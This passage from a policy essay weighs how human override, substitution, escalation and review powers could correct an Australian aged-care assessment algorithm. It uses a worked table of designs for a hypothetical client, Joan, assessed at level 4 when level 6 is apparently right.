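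Green's criticism is stronger for some tasks than for others. Allegheny's hotline workers noticed many scores that were too low, and Colorado's child protection teams probably did better than an algorithm alone would have. Both groups had information that the score left out. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and suitable intentions. Joan's assessor has the knowledge but lacks the power, while a delegate with a substitution power but little information on file would lack the knowledge.

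Australian aged care also shows that an agency can defend a questionable tool without promising to oversee its results. The department removed the override and justified the algorithm by citing consistency, earlier trials and the number of assessments. Refusing to restore human judgement would not have weakened that defence. Green's institutional checks also take time, and the independent review of the IAT will not report until 2027. An override could help Joan in the meantime, provided the government did not use it as a reason to delay fixing the tool. The Ombudsman recommended both a power of substitution and an independent clinical evaluation, which together guard against that risk better than either would alone.

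### Joan's case under each design

The table assumes that Joan's answers remain accurate and that level 6 is the right level. The speeds are rough estimates and exclude the wait for a first assessment.

| Design | Who decides | Test | Likely speed | Result for Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual processing for listed groups | An official | A diagnosis on the list | Weeks | No help, because Parkinson's disease is not on the list |
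| Manual processing on request | An official | Overall need | Weeks | Possibly level 6, if she knows to ask and has good evidence |
| Judgement confined to scoring | The assessor | The scoring manual | Same day | Level 4, unless the assessor records false answers |
| Override by the assessor | The assessor, with written reasons | The result is inaccurate in her professional judgement | Same day | Level 6, if the delegate has the power to approve it |
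| Substitution by a delegate | The delegate | Clinically inappropriate, or not in Joan's best interests | Days | Level 6, if the assessor's notes persuade the delegate |
| Escalation to a central team | Department staff | Whether the answers are wrong | Weeks | Level 4, though her case may help to improve the questions |
| Exceptions route | An official named in the law | Exceptional circumstances, or a serious risk of harm | Weeks | Possibly level 4 on the test of rarity, and level 6 on the test of harm |
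| Internal review and tribunal | A new official, then the tribunal | Whether the decision followed the Act and rules | Months | Level 4, if the rules require it for her answers |
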